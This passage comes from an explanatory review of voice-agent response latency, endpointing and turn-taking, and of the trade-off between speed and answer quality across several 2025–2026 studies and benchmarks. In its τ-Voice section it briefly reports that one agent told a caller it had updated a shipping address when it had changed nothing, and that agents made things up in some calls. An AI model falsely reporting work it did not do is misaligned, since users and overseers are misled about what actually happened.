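Waiting did affect whether visitors asked a second question. Across 324,029 conversations, 23 percent did, and each doubling of the wait lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The congestion estimate is almost the same, though less certain. Nearly all of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Visitors were about equally likely to continue when typical waits were between 10 and 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, the share who continued was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

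When both answers are slow, a vote doesn't measure the harm from the delay, because the visitor only says which answer is better. An agent could therefore do well in side-by-side comparisons and still lose users because it is slow.

Visitors to compar:IA know that they are testing models, so Chen and colleagues also analysed 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access. Again, slower replies made people less likely to send another message. Replies were much quicker than on compar:IA, with a median of 6 seconds, and most of the decline in follow-up messages appeared once replies were slower than the fastest tenth. The result is less certain for GPT-4 and its successors, for which the estimate based on congestion could not be distinguished from zero.

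These estimates assume that congestion affects people only by making them wait. An overloaded server may also slow the whole website, and on busy days the models on compar:IA wrote slightly less reasoning. Asking another question is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction, since some people stop because they have what they need.

### Why the results differ

Several of the apparent contradictions arise because the researchers changed different parts of the wait.

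| Comparison | Medium | Wait before the first word | Delivery after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maslych and colleagues | Speech | 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds | Ordinary speech |
| Tan and colleagues | Text | 2, 9 or 20 seconds | Always 25 tokens per second |
| Chen and colleagues, stored answers | Text | Not varied separately | Streamed, or complete almost at once |
| Chen and colleagues, congestion | Text | Varied together with the pace of streaming | Faster or slower streaming |

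A pause before the first word can look like thinking, but slower streaming adds no such sign because the reader can already see the answer taking shape. This would explain why Tan and colleagues found a small benefit from waiting and Chen and colleagues found none, although none of these studies varied the initial pause and the streaming speed independently.

The task matters because people expect some tasks to take more thought than others. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Efendić and colleagues in which people trusted an algorithm's predictions less when it produced them slowly, apparently because they thought prediction was easy for a computer. During a delay, someone who has asked for career advice may well believe that the agent is weighing the options, but Ana has no reason to believe this when she only wants the price of a hotel on Friday. A slower answer isn't necessarily a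 better one, since in the experiments that held the text back, the delay didn't change the text.

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, delay changed participants' opinions but not their actions. The reverse happened on compar:IA, where delay changed what visitors did but not how they voted. This is probably because the two groups used the models under different conditions. Tan and colleagues' participants had agreed to finish three tasks for payment, so the tasks largely determined how often they consulted the model. Visitors to compar:IA could leave at any time, and some of them waited far longer than 20 seconds. The behaviour of people who are free to leave is the better guide for a developer who wants to know whether people will keep using an agent.

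### From text to speech

The penalty for instant answers does not apply directly to speech, because a spoken answer takes time to say and the listener always hears it gradually, however quickly it starts. The votes on compar:IA therefore do not support making a voice agent wait before it speaks.

Tan and colleagues' results also don't support a nine-second silence on a telephone call, because their participants saw a pulsing cursor that showed an answer was coming and could reread the task while they waited. When people spoke to an agent, a delay of only 6.5 seconds made it seem less competent. A delay may still suggest deliberation in speech, but any benefit would have to outweigh the awkwardness of the silence.

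The pauses in Jiang and colleagues' chatbot may not suit a voice agent, even though they came from people talking face to face. A counsellor who stays silent for ten seconds can nod and keep looking at the client, and the chatbot had its status line. A voice agent that paused that long without any such signal could sound as if the call had dropped, and the person might start talking again just as the agent began its reply.

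Slow voice agents may well get fewer follow-up questions too, since the spoken experiments also found people less willing to return to a slow agent. The size of that effect can't be estimated from the compar:IA and WildChat figures, because those are based on the time until a written answer was complete, often tens of seconds, while a voice agent's response latency covers only the silence before it starts to speak.

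## Why do agents reply late, and why do they cut people off?

A voice agent often replies late because it waits through a silence to make sure the person has finished, and it cuts people off when that wait is too short. Faster computers reduce most of the other delays, but they can't reveal any sooner whether a silence will last.

### Where the time goes

A cascaded system must do five things between the end of a person's turn and the first sound of its reply. *Voice-Light* (Braun, 2026) timed four of them in a cascaded agent that runs in a web browser. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) timed speech recognition in two cascaded agents that negotiate freight prices with truckers.

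| Part of the delay | From | Until | Median (ms) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpointing wait | End of speech | Decision that the turn is over | 502 | Braun |
| Recognition | End of speech | Final transcript | 231 and 237 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| First token | Language model starts | First word of the answer | 336 | Braun |
| First audio | First word of the answer | First piece of synthetic speech | 444 | Braun |
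| Network | Server sends the audio | Browser plays it | 95 | Braun |

These times add up to more than the response latency because some of the work happens at the same time. Braun's four medians total 1,377 ms, but the median delay the user heard was 836 ms. Recognition also overlaps with the endpointing wait. In the freight tests, the final transcript was ready before the end-of-turn decision in more than 99 percent of replies, so a faster recogniser would have made almost no difference.

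An agent can save more time by preparing a reply before it knows it will need one. After about 0.16 seconds of silence, Braun's agent starts writing an answer and turning it into speech, but plays nothing. If the person says new words, the agent discards the answer. In nine of the 13 turns that Braun traced in detail, the agent used an answer prepared this way, and the server began sending audio after a median of 667 ms, compared with 1,513 ms in the other four. One person held all of these conversations, and some of the difference may arise because easy turns are also easier to prepare for.

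Once the other work overlaps, the endpointing wait stands out. At 502 ms, it was about 60 percent as long as the whole delay in Braun's sessions. Developers may not expect so long a wait, since *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) allows only 150 to 300 ms for endpointing and recognition together. The time to first token is less predictable. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) recorded 278 to 784 ms with cloud language models, while speech synthesis took a steady 220 ms or so.

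The freight agents were much slower, with median latencies of 2.6 and 3.1 seconds. About two-thirds of their replies involved a call to another program, for example to check whether a price was allowed, and each call added about a second. One agent also sent its audio through a distant server, which took 637 ms in total, compared with 188 ms for the agent on the same computer as the test. Endpointing caused some of the longest waits. The slower agent usually detected within 578 ms that the trucker had finished, but in 31 percent of its replies it did not detect this and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds.

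### Why no fixed wait works well

The simplest endpointing rule is to reply after a fixed length of silence, θ. The agent then waits θ seconds even after a plain "yes", and it interrupts whenever the user pauses mid-turn for longer than θ. When Ana asked "How much is the hotel … on Friday?", she paused for 0.6 seconds. With θ set to 0.5 seconds, the agent would have cut her off. Raising θ to 0.7 seconds would have let her finish, but the agent would then wait that long after every other question too.

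An illustrative example shows how steep the trade-off can be. Suppose that each turn contains two pauses, and that pause lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.4 seconds, so that short pauses are common and long ones increasingly rare. Then:

```
share of pauses longer than θ       =  e^(−θ/0.4)
share of turns with a false cut-in  =  1 − (1 − e^(−θ/0.4))²
```

If an agent waits for 1.0 second of silence before replying, it cuts in during about 16 percent of turns, because 8 percent of pauses last longer than that. Shortening the wait to 0.5 seconds makes every reply half a second faster, but 29 percent of pauses are longer than that, so the agent cuts in during about 49 percent of turns.

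To choose between the two, a developer has to decide how bad a false cut-in is compared with a delay. A simple cost function expresses both in seconds:

```
cost(θ)  =  θ + λ × (share of turns with a false cut-in)
```

The penalty λ is how many seconds of waiting would be as bad as one false cut-in. The table continues the illustrative example with two values of λ.

| Wait θ | Turns with a false cut-in | Cost if λ = 1 second | Cost if λ = 5 seconds |
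|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 49% | 0.99 | 2.95 |
| 1.0 s | 16% | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 1.5 s | 5% | 1.55 | 1.73 |

The shortest of these waits is best if a false cut-in is only as bad as one second of waiting, and the longest is best if it is as bad as five. Waiting 1.0 seconds becomes better than waiting 0.5 seconds when the penalty for a false cut-in exceeds about 1.5 seconds of waiting. A developer might reasonably set a low penalty for a kitchen timer and a high one for a phone line where people describe medical symptoms.

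Real pauses can be longer than the ones in this example. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measured 633 pauses in video calls between Turkish speakers, with a median length of 0.5 seconds. An agent with a fixed wait would have to stay silent for 1.38 seconds after every turn to cut in on no more than 10 percent of those pauses. When people talk to each other, a gap half that long can suggest reluctance. The calls involved only six speakers, and people may pause differently when they talk to a machine.

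In the freight tests, which used working software, one agent's speech detector needed 0.2 seconds of silence to treat the trucker as finished, and the other's needed 0.55 seconds. Over 77 calls each, the first split the trucker's recorded lines in the middle 513 times and the second 43 times. However, the agent with the shorter setting talked over the trucker only once, because it joined the pieces before answering. Deciding too early that someone has finished does little harm if the agent can still revise that decision before it speaks.

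A long wait doesn't rule out false cut-ins either. The program that played the trucker's lines waited for 2 seconds of silence before starting the next one. GPT‑Live sometimes pauses in the middle of an answer, and 22 times the program treated a pause as the end of a turn and started its line just as GPT‑Live resumed.

### Changing the wait from turn to turn

*A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems* (Raux and Eskenazi, 2009) replaces the fixed wait with a decision the agent makes repeatedly during a silence. At each moment, the agent compares the expected penalty for speaking while the person still has the floor with the expected penalty for waiting after the person has finished. The penalty for waiting grows as the silence lengthens.

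```
expected cost of speaking  =  (1 − P) × C
expected cost of waiting   =  P × k × t
```

Here P is the probability that the person has finished, C is the penalty for cutting them off, t is the length of the silence so far, and k sets how quickly the penalty for waiting rises. The agent starts speaking as soon as the penalty for speaking is lower than the penalty for waiting.

P also rises during the silence, because most pauses would have ended by then. When the silence begins, the agent makes a first estimate, p, from what the person has said and what it had asked them. If pauses are exponential with mean m, Bayes' rule then gives:

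```
P  =  p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−t/m))
```

The same costs can therefore lead to very different waits. The following waits assume the mean pause of 0.4 seconds from the earlier example and the costs that Raux and Eskenazi used in their live test (C = 5,000 and k = 1 per millisecond). If the agent initially estimates a 90 percent probability that the person has finished, it speaks after about 0.28 seconds. At 50 percent it waits 0.76 seconds, and at 20 percent it waits 1.14 seconds.

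They tried the method on a public telephone line that gave out bus times in a North American city. For ten days, the line used either their method or a fixed wait of 555 ms. Their method shortened the average latency by 193 ms. The rate of false cut-ins was 1.5 percentage points lower, though that could be chance. In tests on recorded calls, the agent could also decide that a caller had finished without first detecting a pause, which it did in 30 to 40 percent of turns. For example, it has little reason to wait after a caller answers "yes" to "Is this correct?"

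Raux and Eskenazi set the penalties for cut-ins and gaps themselves. They suggest that experiments with users would better show how much worse a cut-in is than a gap.

### Using wording and intonation

Agents can use some of the cues in wording and intonation that people use to tell when a turn is ending. In *Turn-Yielding Cues in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Gravano and Hirschberg (2009) looked for such cues in recordings of pairs working on a task together. The likelihood that the listener would try to take the turn rose linearly with the number of intonation, voice and grammar cues the speaker gave at once.

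Some agents now use a small language model to estimate from the transcript, when a silence begins, whether the person has finished. If the person seems to have finished, the agent replies early. Otherwise, it waits until a longer time limit has passed. The transcript can be misleading, though. When Ana pauses after "How much is the hotel", her words already form a complete question, and nothing in them shows that she is about to add "on Friday".

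Bayrak and colleagues found that this happens often enough to limit the benefit. They trained a language model on Turkish conversations and added it to the fixed wait. At the same rate of interruptions, the model cut the average delay of 1.38 seconds by only about 0.1 seconds. Timing information, such as how long the speaker had been talking, was about as useful as the words. On recordings the model hadn't seen, using both worked better than using either alone.

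Wording helped more on the bus line, probably because the system asked narrow questions. An agent that has asked "Where do you want to go?" can recognise a complete answer fairly easily. This is harder in free conversation, where a speaker can add another clause to almost any sentence.

Learned detectors can also do worse than a simple timer. Braun compared an early version of one with a silence-only rule, using recorded conversations between people. Each made one false cut-in across 37 pauses, but the learned detector took 770 ms on average to detect the end of a turn, compared with 656 ms for the silence rule. With so few pauses, one more error would have changed the comparison. *TurnBench* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. In that test, detectors that used only sound cut in too often, while those that also used language kept their false alarms within the limit.

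A speaker who finishes a sentence may not want an answer. They might just be remarking that they have always liked that part of town. In *HiThink Turn*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a detector to judge separately whether a sentence is complete and whether the speaker wants a response, updating its judgement every 240 ms. The detector still depends partly on silence. When it wrongly treated complete English sentences as unfinished, the recordings often had little or no silence at the end, and adding 0.3 seconds of silence corrected 61.5 percent of those errors.

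Mistaking a backchannel for an answer can have serious consequences. In a separate set of freight calls, the test program said things like "uh-huh" and "ok" while the agent was speaking. With default settings, both cascaded agents stopped talking almost every time. In 5 of their 30 calls, an "ok" spoken over the agent led it to record a deal the trucker had not accepted.

### Forecasting who will speak next

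An endpointing model estimates whether the person has finished speaking. Voice activity projection, which Ekstedt and Skantze introduced in 2022, instead forecasts when each of the two speakers will be talking over the next two seconds. The original design divides those two seconds into four stretches and predicts whether each speaker will be talking in each one. These eight yes-or-no predictions can form 256 patterns, and the model assigns a probability to each. The training data needs no hand labeling, because each recording shows what the speakers did next.

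Suppose Ana is finishing her question. If, in the most likely patterns, she falls silent while the other speaker starts, the agent can get ready and reply almost at once. If she resumes after half a second, it should wait. The forecast updates continuously while she talks, so the agent doesn't need a silence to begin. *A Hierarchical End-of-Turn Model with Primary Speaker Segmentation for Real-Time Conversational AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes ordinary endpointing, which looks for the end of one person's speech, from projection, which models how the two speakers affect each other.

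When somebody starts talking over an agent, an interruption and a backchannel sound alike at first, so the agent needs to hear more speech to tell them apart. In *TurnBench*, voice activity projection took about one second to do this reliably. Detectors that reacted within about a fifth of a second tended to miss interruptions or to make the agent stop for backchannels. Predicting who will speak also doesn't show whether a reply is wanted, since people often take a turn just to keep a conversation going.

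### Choosing speech or silence in every frame

*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-duplex model that divides time into frames of 80 ms. In each frame, the model takes in the newest 80 ms of the user's audio and its own previous output, then calculates a probability for everything it could produce next, including pieces of words, short pauses, and markers for taking or giving up the floor. A set of rules removes the options that make no sense at that point. While the model is silent, for example, it can only stay silent or take the floor. The model then chooses from the remaining options.

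This model needs no separate silence threshold. Ana's 0.6-second pause lasts about seven frames, and in each one the model can use the length of the silence so far together with her words and tone of voice. It can start replying as soon as the evidence is strong enough, or produce an "mm-hm" while she is still talking.

The trade-off remains because a model that takes the floor more readily answers sooner but also cuts in more often. *FLEXI* (2025) found this pattern in a comparison of several models. Kim (2026), in *DiffuPlex*, reports that Moshi took the floor during nearly every test pause and PersonaPlex during about a third. According to *DuplexSLA* (2026), open full-duplex models handle pauses badly unless trained specifically to handle them.

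Even commercial agents have trouble with natural hesitations. When *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested voice agents on hesitant speech, interruption rates ranged from 13.5 percent for GPT-Realtime to 47.9 percent for Ultravox. The agents that started work earliest did not interrupt the most. Grok called outside tools before the user had finished in 41.6 percent of cases, compared with 23.2 percent for Ultravox, but it interrupted about half as often. As with Braun's agent, starting early caused no interruption as long as the agent kept quiet.

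Overlapping speech can also make a model's answer incoherent. Many full-duplex models merge the user's speech and their own output into a single stream. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* that if such a model doesn't stop quickly when interrupted, the user's words can interfere with its answer. A version that kept the two streams apart largely avoided this problem but was worse at answering questions.

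A model that makes a decision every 80 ms can still take much longer to reply. In the freight tests, GPT‑Live's answer started 800 ms after the end of the trucker's line, according to its own timestamps. Passing the audio through the network and OpenAI's service in both directions added about 1.4 seconds, and the test computer added some further delay, bringing the median wait to 2.4 seconds. GPT‑Live has no separate endpointing stage, but it was not clearly faster than the quicker of the two cascades.

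### Who gets cut off

An agent with a short wait cuts in more often on people who pause for longer. In the illustrative example, an agent that waited 1.0 second cut in during 16 percent of turns when the person's pauses averaged 0.4 seconds. If the pauses averaged 0.8 seconds, the same agent would cut in during 49 percent of turns, the same rate as if the wait had been halved instead.

Voice assistants often cut off people who stutter. Stuttering can include blocks, in which a person is trying to speak but no words come out, and an endpointing model can easily mistake a block for the end of a turn. In *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter, and about 4 in 10 reported that voice assistants cut them off often or always. One participant said of being cut off, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech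 worse."

The researchers, who worked at Apple, then measured the problem with recorded commands. Apple's endpointing model calculates the likelihood that a person has finished speaking, and stops listening once that likelihood passes a threshold. Its developers had set the threshold so that the model cut off 3 percent of commands from the general population. For 41 people with a moderate or severe stutter, it cut off 23.8 percent of commands on average, and for seven of them it cut off more than half. People who had more blocks were cut off more often.

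Lea and colleagues then raised the threshold, using recordings from another 50 people who stutter. They calculated separate settings for mild, moderate and severe stuttering and tested all of them on the original 41 people.

| Threshold set for | Commands cut off | Median delay before the system stopped listening |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
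| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

The smallest change removed about 79 percent of the cut-offs but added 1.2 seconds to the median delay before the assistant began to prepare an answer. Someone who loses half their commands would probably accept this, while most other users would find it slow. Letting people choose a longer wait therefore makes more sense than giving everyone the same one. The participants made these recordings in advance, so the study doesn't show how they would feel about the longer delays in use.

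A button can avoid the trade-off. Some phones let people hold one down while they speak, and the assistant stops listening only when they release it. All 27 survey participants who had used this feature found it useful, and several said they no longer felt rushed. The feature doesn't help people whose hands are busy or who can't easily press a button.

Slower speakers and people using a second language probably face the same problem if they pause longer to find their words. Lea and colleagues' figures cover only people who stutter, so they can't show how large the effect is for other groups.

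Better prediction may not help everyone equally. Bayrak and colleagues' Turkish model recognised the end of a turn better than a general language model did, but only when it had been trained on other conversations by the same speakers. They also tested a commercial multilingual detector that lists Turkish among its supported languages. When a speaker fell silent, it was only slightly better than chance at telling a finished turn from a pause.

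## Does a quicker reply mean a worse answer?

A quicker reply is often worse when a developer speeds up a given model by letting it reason less. But newer voice agents can be both quicker and more accurate than older ones, and much of the gap in quality between spoken and typed answers has nothing to do with speed.

Some questions take work before an agent can say anything useful. If Ana asks whether the hotel is still cheaper on Sunday once breakfast is included, the agent has to look up two prices, add the breakfasts and compare the totals. To answer at once, it would have to guess. A smaller language model starts writing sooner but stores less knowledge. An agent can also start replying before the user's turn ends, but it may then miss the last clause, such as Ana's "on Friday".

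Producing the first token sooner may not help much, because an agent can start talking only once it has a complete sentence. LiveKit's *Benchmarks* therefore times a language model's first complete sentence as well as its first token.

### The same tasks by voice and by text

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging a purchase or changing a flight. The tasks came from an existing test for text agents, so voice and text agents could be compared directly. A language model wrote the caller's lines and a speech synthesiser spoke them. Caller and agent exchanged audio every 200 ms, so they could talk over each other. An agent completed a task if it left the company's database in the correct state and gave the caller the right information.

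In the "clean" calls, the caller had an American accent, never interrupted and phoned from a quiet place. The "realistic" calls added other accents, background noise, lost audio, interruptions, backchannels and remarks meant for somebody else. The table's last four columns describe the agents' behaviour in the realistic calls.

| Provider | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, realistic | Latency | Responsiveness | Interruptions | Selectivity |
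|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 31% | 26% | 1.14 s | 69% | 21% | 54% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 35% | 0.90 s | 100% | 14% | 6% |
| xAI | 51% | 38% | 1.15 s | 83% | 84% | 57% |

Latency here is the average of how long the agent took to reply and how long it took to stop talking when the caller interrupted. Responsiveness is the average of the share of turns the agent answered and the share of the caller's interruptions for which it stopped within two seconds. Interruptions are the times the agent interrupted the caller, as a percentage of the caller's turns. Selectivity is the share of backchannels, coughs and asides that the agent correctly ignored.

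OpenAI's agent was the fastest and the most responsive, but it reacted to nearly everything it should have ignored. These results may be connected, because an agent that treats every sound as meant for it will rarely miss a turn and doesn't need to spend time working out whether a cough matters. It also interrupted callers least, so it wasn't hasty in every respect.

The agent's work wasn't noticeably worse for its speed, either. It completed 35 percent of the realistic tasks, compared with 38 percent for xAI's slower agent and 26 percent for Google's agent. But three agents are too few to establish how speed and accuracy are related in general.

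Comparison with text models suggests that much of the voice agents' lower score comes from not reasoning before they answer, rather than from speaking. GPT-5, a text model that reasons first, completed 85 percent of the tasks. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't, completed 54 percent, only 3 points more than the best voice agent in clean calls. On the telephone company's tasks, xAI's voice agent completed 58 percent and GPT-4.1 completed 34 percent.

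Mishearing accounts for another part, and a longer wait before replying wouldn't correct a misheard name. Ray and colleagues examined 43 clean calls that failed on tasks that text models could do and most voice agents couldn't. The agent was at fault in 34 of them, including 13 with logic errors, 10 with transcription errors and 6 in which it made something up. One agent told a caller that it had updated a shipping address when it had changed nothing. Names and email addresses caused particular trouble, even when the caller spelled them out, because the agent couldn't proceed without confirming the caller's identity. In the retail tasks, unfamiliar accents alone cut xAI's success rate from 48 to 30 percent but barely affected Google's.

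### Comparing different models

The gap is larger in a test of harder questions. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted 2,931 questions from five text benchmarks for a synthetic voice to read aloud. The questions covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, web research, short facts and details from long documents. The table shows some of the systems they tested. Waiting time is measured to the first sound for voice models and to the first token for text models.

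| System | Medium | Mathematics | Average of five topics | Time to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Voice | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.13 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash audio | Voice | 3.5% | 10.3% | 0.87 s |
| GPT-realtime | Voice | 6.1% | 11.3% | 2.69 s |
| GPT-4o | Text | 10.4% | 16.5% | 1.04 s |
| GPT-5, low effort | Text | 74.8% | 51.7% | 4.54 s |
| GPT-5, high effort | Text | 63.5% | 54.0% | 35.9 s |

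Lin and colleagues compare writing to drafting and speaking to a live performance. A text model can try an approach, correct a mistake and start again before showing an answer. A voice model has to start answering within a second or so and can't take back what the listener has heard. They suggest that this is why voice models reason badly, but they say their study can't isolate the cause because it compares commercial systems that differ in many ways.

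Their own figures support that caution. GPT-4o, answering in text, scored only about 5 points more than GPT-realtime and started sooner. The big jump in score is from GPT-4o to GPT-5, both text models. ChatGPT's voice mode also ran on a model from the GPT-4o era until OpenAI replaced it in July 2026 (Willison, 2026), so users who found it less clever than typed ChatGPT were comparing an old model with a new one as well as voice with text.

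Taking longer doesn't reliably improve the answer either. GPT-5 took about eight times as long to start replying at high effort as at low effort. Its average score rose by 2 points, but it did worse at mathematics. Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, took 15.1 seconds with its thinking mode and 2.4 seconds without it, and its average accuracy fell from 1.7 to 1.5 percent when thinking. Sierra, the company behind τ-Voice, has also found agents with similar accuracy where one takes nine times as long as another.

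### Comparing settings of one model

A cleaner test is to vary how much a single model reasons, which developers can now do themselves. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* describes five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-Realtime-2, with the lower ones meant for simple exchanges where a short wait matters more.

The following figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in December 2026. The reasoning score is for spoken logic and reasoning questions, and the task score comes from a version of τ-Voice.

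| Model and setting | Reasoning | Tasks | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 71.3% | 26.2% | 0.96 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 37.7% | 2.99 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, minimal | 86.8% | 38.0% | 0.97 s |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1, high | 95.8% | 45.7% | 1.21 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low | 89.0% | 59.3% | 1.24 s |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra, medium | 90.1% | 74.5% | 1.34 s |
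| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 0.81 s |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 98.3% | 75.0% | 0.39 s |
| Phonic 1.1, high | 99.5% | 82.8% | 0.80 s |

With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and GPT-Realtime-2.1 gave better answers but started them later. Gemini scored 11.5 points higher on the tasks and took two seconds longer to start replying, while GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 7.7 points higher with only about a quarter of a second of added delay.

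The trade-off is much weaker from one generation to the next. Gemini 3.8 Live with extended thinking completed 68.6 percent of tasks and started talking after 1.35 seconds, beating Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at high effort on both measures. Gemini 4 Live then improved on both figures. In Artificial Analysis's November listing, xAI's Grok Voice Fast 1.0 completed 27.4 percent of tasks and started talking after 0.78 seconds, while the slower Grok Voice 1.0 completed 52.1 percent and took 1.25 seconds. Grok Voice 3.0 then completed more tasks than either, at almost the speed of Grok Voice Fast 1.0. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later account of the same test, attributes most of the recent progress to explicit reasoning. It reports that the best voice agent's score rose from 30 percent in August 2025 to 67 percent in April 2026, and that the largest single step came from a reasoning model.

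Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio on the reasoning questions, so its times don't show how long a caller waits while an agent searches a database. The first audio may also be a phrase such as "let me check that", which GPT-Realtime-2 can open with while it reasons, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*.

### Handing the hard part to a slower model

An agent can avoid some of the trade-off between speed and quality by splitting the work between two models. One model talks with the user and passes difficult questions to a slower model, which reasons, searches or uses tools in the background.

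GPT-Live-1 works this way. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in July 2026, paired with GPT-5.5, and let users choose between instant replies and two levels of deeper reasoning. The speaking model keeps the conversation going during the search and brings in the result when it arrives. *One model talks another one thinks* gives OpenAI's scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 84.2 percent for GPT-Live-1 at high effort and 45.3 percent for the previous voice mode. That improvement reflects both delegation and a much newer model.

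Since September, developers have been able to choose the background model. The two GPT-Live-1 rows in the table use the same speaking model with different background models. Replacing Sol at low effort with Astra at medium effort raised task success by 15 points and delayed the first sound by only 0.1 seconds. These rows are less directly comparable with those for other models because GPT-Live-1 had additional instructions to delegate its reasoning and a differently configured caller.

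It is less clear how much GPT-Live-1 improved the timing itself. OpenAI reports that it scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, which tests pauses, interruptions and changes of speaker. But on the part that Artificial Analysis uses, the two GPT-Live-1 versions scored 94.9 and 97.3 percent, compared with 92.7 and 95.7 percent for the two GPT-Realtime-2.1 versions.

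The handover between the models can lose information. Lin and colleagues built a system in which GPT-5 reasoned and a faster model turned its work into speech. The system answered 59.1 percent of the mathematics questions correctly, far more than any other voice system they tested, but GPT-5 scored 74.8 percent in text. The speaking model sometimes contradicted the reasoning it was supposed to report. On questions about long documents, which required exact wording, accuracy fell from 80.8 percent to 0.2 percent. The system also took 10.5 seconds to start speaking, mostly because of slow speech recognition.

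Go, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Context Spanning*, tried to make the handover more faithful. They started from PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model that works in frames of 80 ms, and trained it to produce a special marker whenever its next sentence needed outside information. The steps are then:

1. The marker sends a transcript of the conversation to a background language model.
2. The speaking model begins a sentence whose opening doesn't depend on the answer.
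3. The answer comes back after about 1.1 seconds on average.
4. Software inserts it, as ordinary text, into what the speaking model has read so far.
5. The speaking model finishes its sentence using the answer.

The speaking model can process an inserted answer in one pass, so it rarely has to pause its speech. Inserting 256 frames took 62 ms in total, within the 80 ms available, but inserting 600 frames took 86 ms, which was slightly too long.

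On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the background model supplied a correct answer 70.4 percent of the time, and the agent then spoke a correct answer 62.5 percent of the time. An earlier system, MoshiRAG, compressed the information before passing it on. Its background model was right 66.2 percent of the time, but only 33.9 percent of its spoken answers were correct. Moshi on its own scored 2.1 percent.

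However, the new model interrupted more often. PersonaPlex wrongly started speaking in 58 percent of synthetic recordings with a pause in the middle of a turn, and the new model did so in 86 percent. In a separate test with tools, the new model interrupted 73.7 percent of the time, compared with 13.5 percent for GPT-Realtime. Go and colleagues added the handover and also trained the model on new synthetic conversations, so the handover may not be the only cause.

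### Thinking while somebody is talking

A system can also work while the user is speaking. Go and colleagues describe StreamRAG, which writes search queries while the user is still talking, and KAME, which consults a language model at fixed intervals throughout the conversation. KAME therefore makes many unnecessary calls. *The Brain That Thinks While Listening* describes FLAIR, a method from a team led by Yoshua Bengio. With FLAIR, a full-duplex model reasons as it listens, without writing the reasoning out.

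An agent can go further and draft a whole reply early, as Braun's did during short silences. When it could use the draft, the wait for a reply was typically less than half as long. But the agent can't use the draft if the person adds something that changes the question. If it has looked up Sunday's price by the time Ana says "on Friday", it has to start again, and she waits as long as she would have without the draft. Early work therefore helps most with questions that become clear before their last word, as it did for the people in the quiz experiment.

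Agents can also reason during their own speech. Playing a sentence aloud takes several seconds, but a computer can usually generate it much faster. A method called STITCH uses the spare time to work out the next step while the listener hears the previous one. Go and colleagues list it as answering 56.7 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 29.0 percent for GLM-4-Voice, another speech model. The method suits answers that an agent can give in stages. It helps less when the first word has to be "yes" or "no", because the agent must finish reasoning before it speaks.

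### Making a turn-based model full-duplex

Full-duplex models tend to be weaker in knowledge and reasoning than the best speech models that wait for a complete turn. In *D2*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the strengths of both by converting turn-based models into full-duplex ones. A turn-based model normally uses later audio to help process each sound, so they trained a copy of its audio-processing component to produce nearly the same output from only the audio received so far. Then they cut ordinary dialogues into short chunks and trained the model to decide in each chunk whether to speak, continue or stop.

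VoiceBench measures general ability with nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and safety. The original turn-based Qwen3-Omni scored 86.8 out of 100. The converted version, using 80 ms chunks, scored 70.1, which was 9 points better than the best existing full-duplex model tested but 17 points worse than the original. Instruction following fell the most, from 80.7 to 37.2.

Longer chunks recovered little of the loss. At 1.04 seconds per chunk, the model took 1.38 seconds to reply instead of 0.52, yet its score rose only to 73.0. Most of the loss must therefore come from something other than the speed of the decisions, perhaps the retraining itself. Longer chunks helped more with timing. The model stayed silent through 62 percent of the pauses in the test, up from 21 percent.

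A second model, LLaMA-Omni 2, lost more when its chunks were short. It scored 48.5 before conversion, 42.0 with 800 ms chunks and 34.7 with 100 ms chunks. The loss of ability from a faster rhythm seems to depend on the model.

### Holding phrases and interruptions

Many of these methods let an agent start talking before it has an answer. A holding phrase such as "let me check" fills the silence, and in a virtual-reality study by Maslych and colleagues, such fillers made slow characters seem quicker. But if Ana was only pausing, "let me check" is still a false cut-in, even though the agent hasn't committed to an answer. Go and colleagues' model used fillers in 96 percent of the tool tests, which may help explain why it interrupted so often.

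A holding phrase also gives the person more time to change the request while the agent works on it. Ana might say, "Actually, make that two rooms." The agent then has to stop, keep Friday in mind, discard the price for one room and work out a new total.

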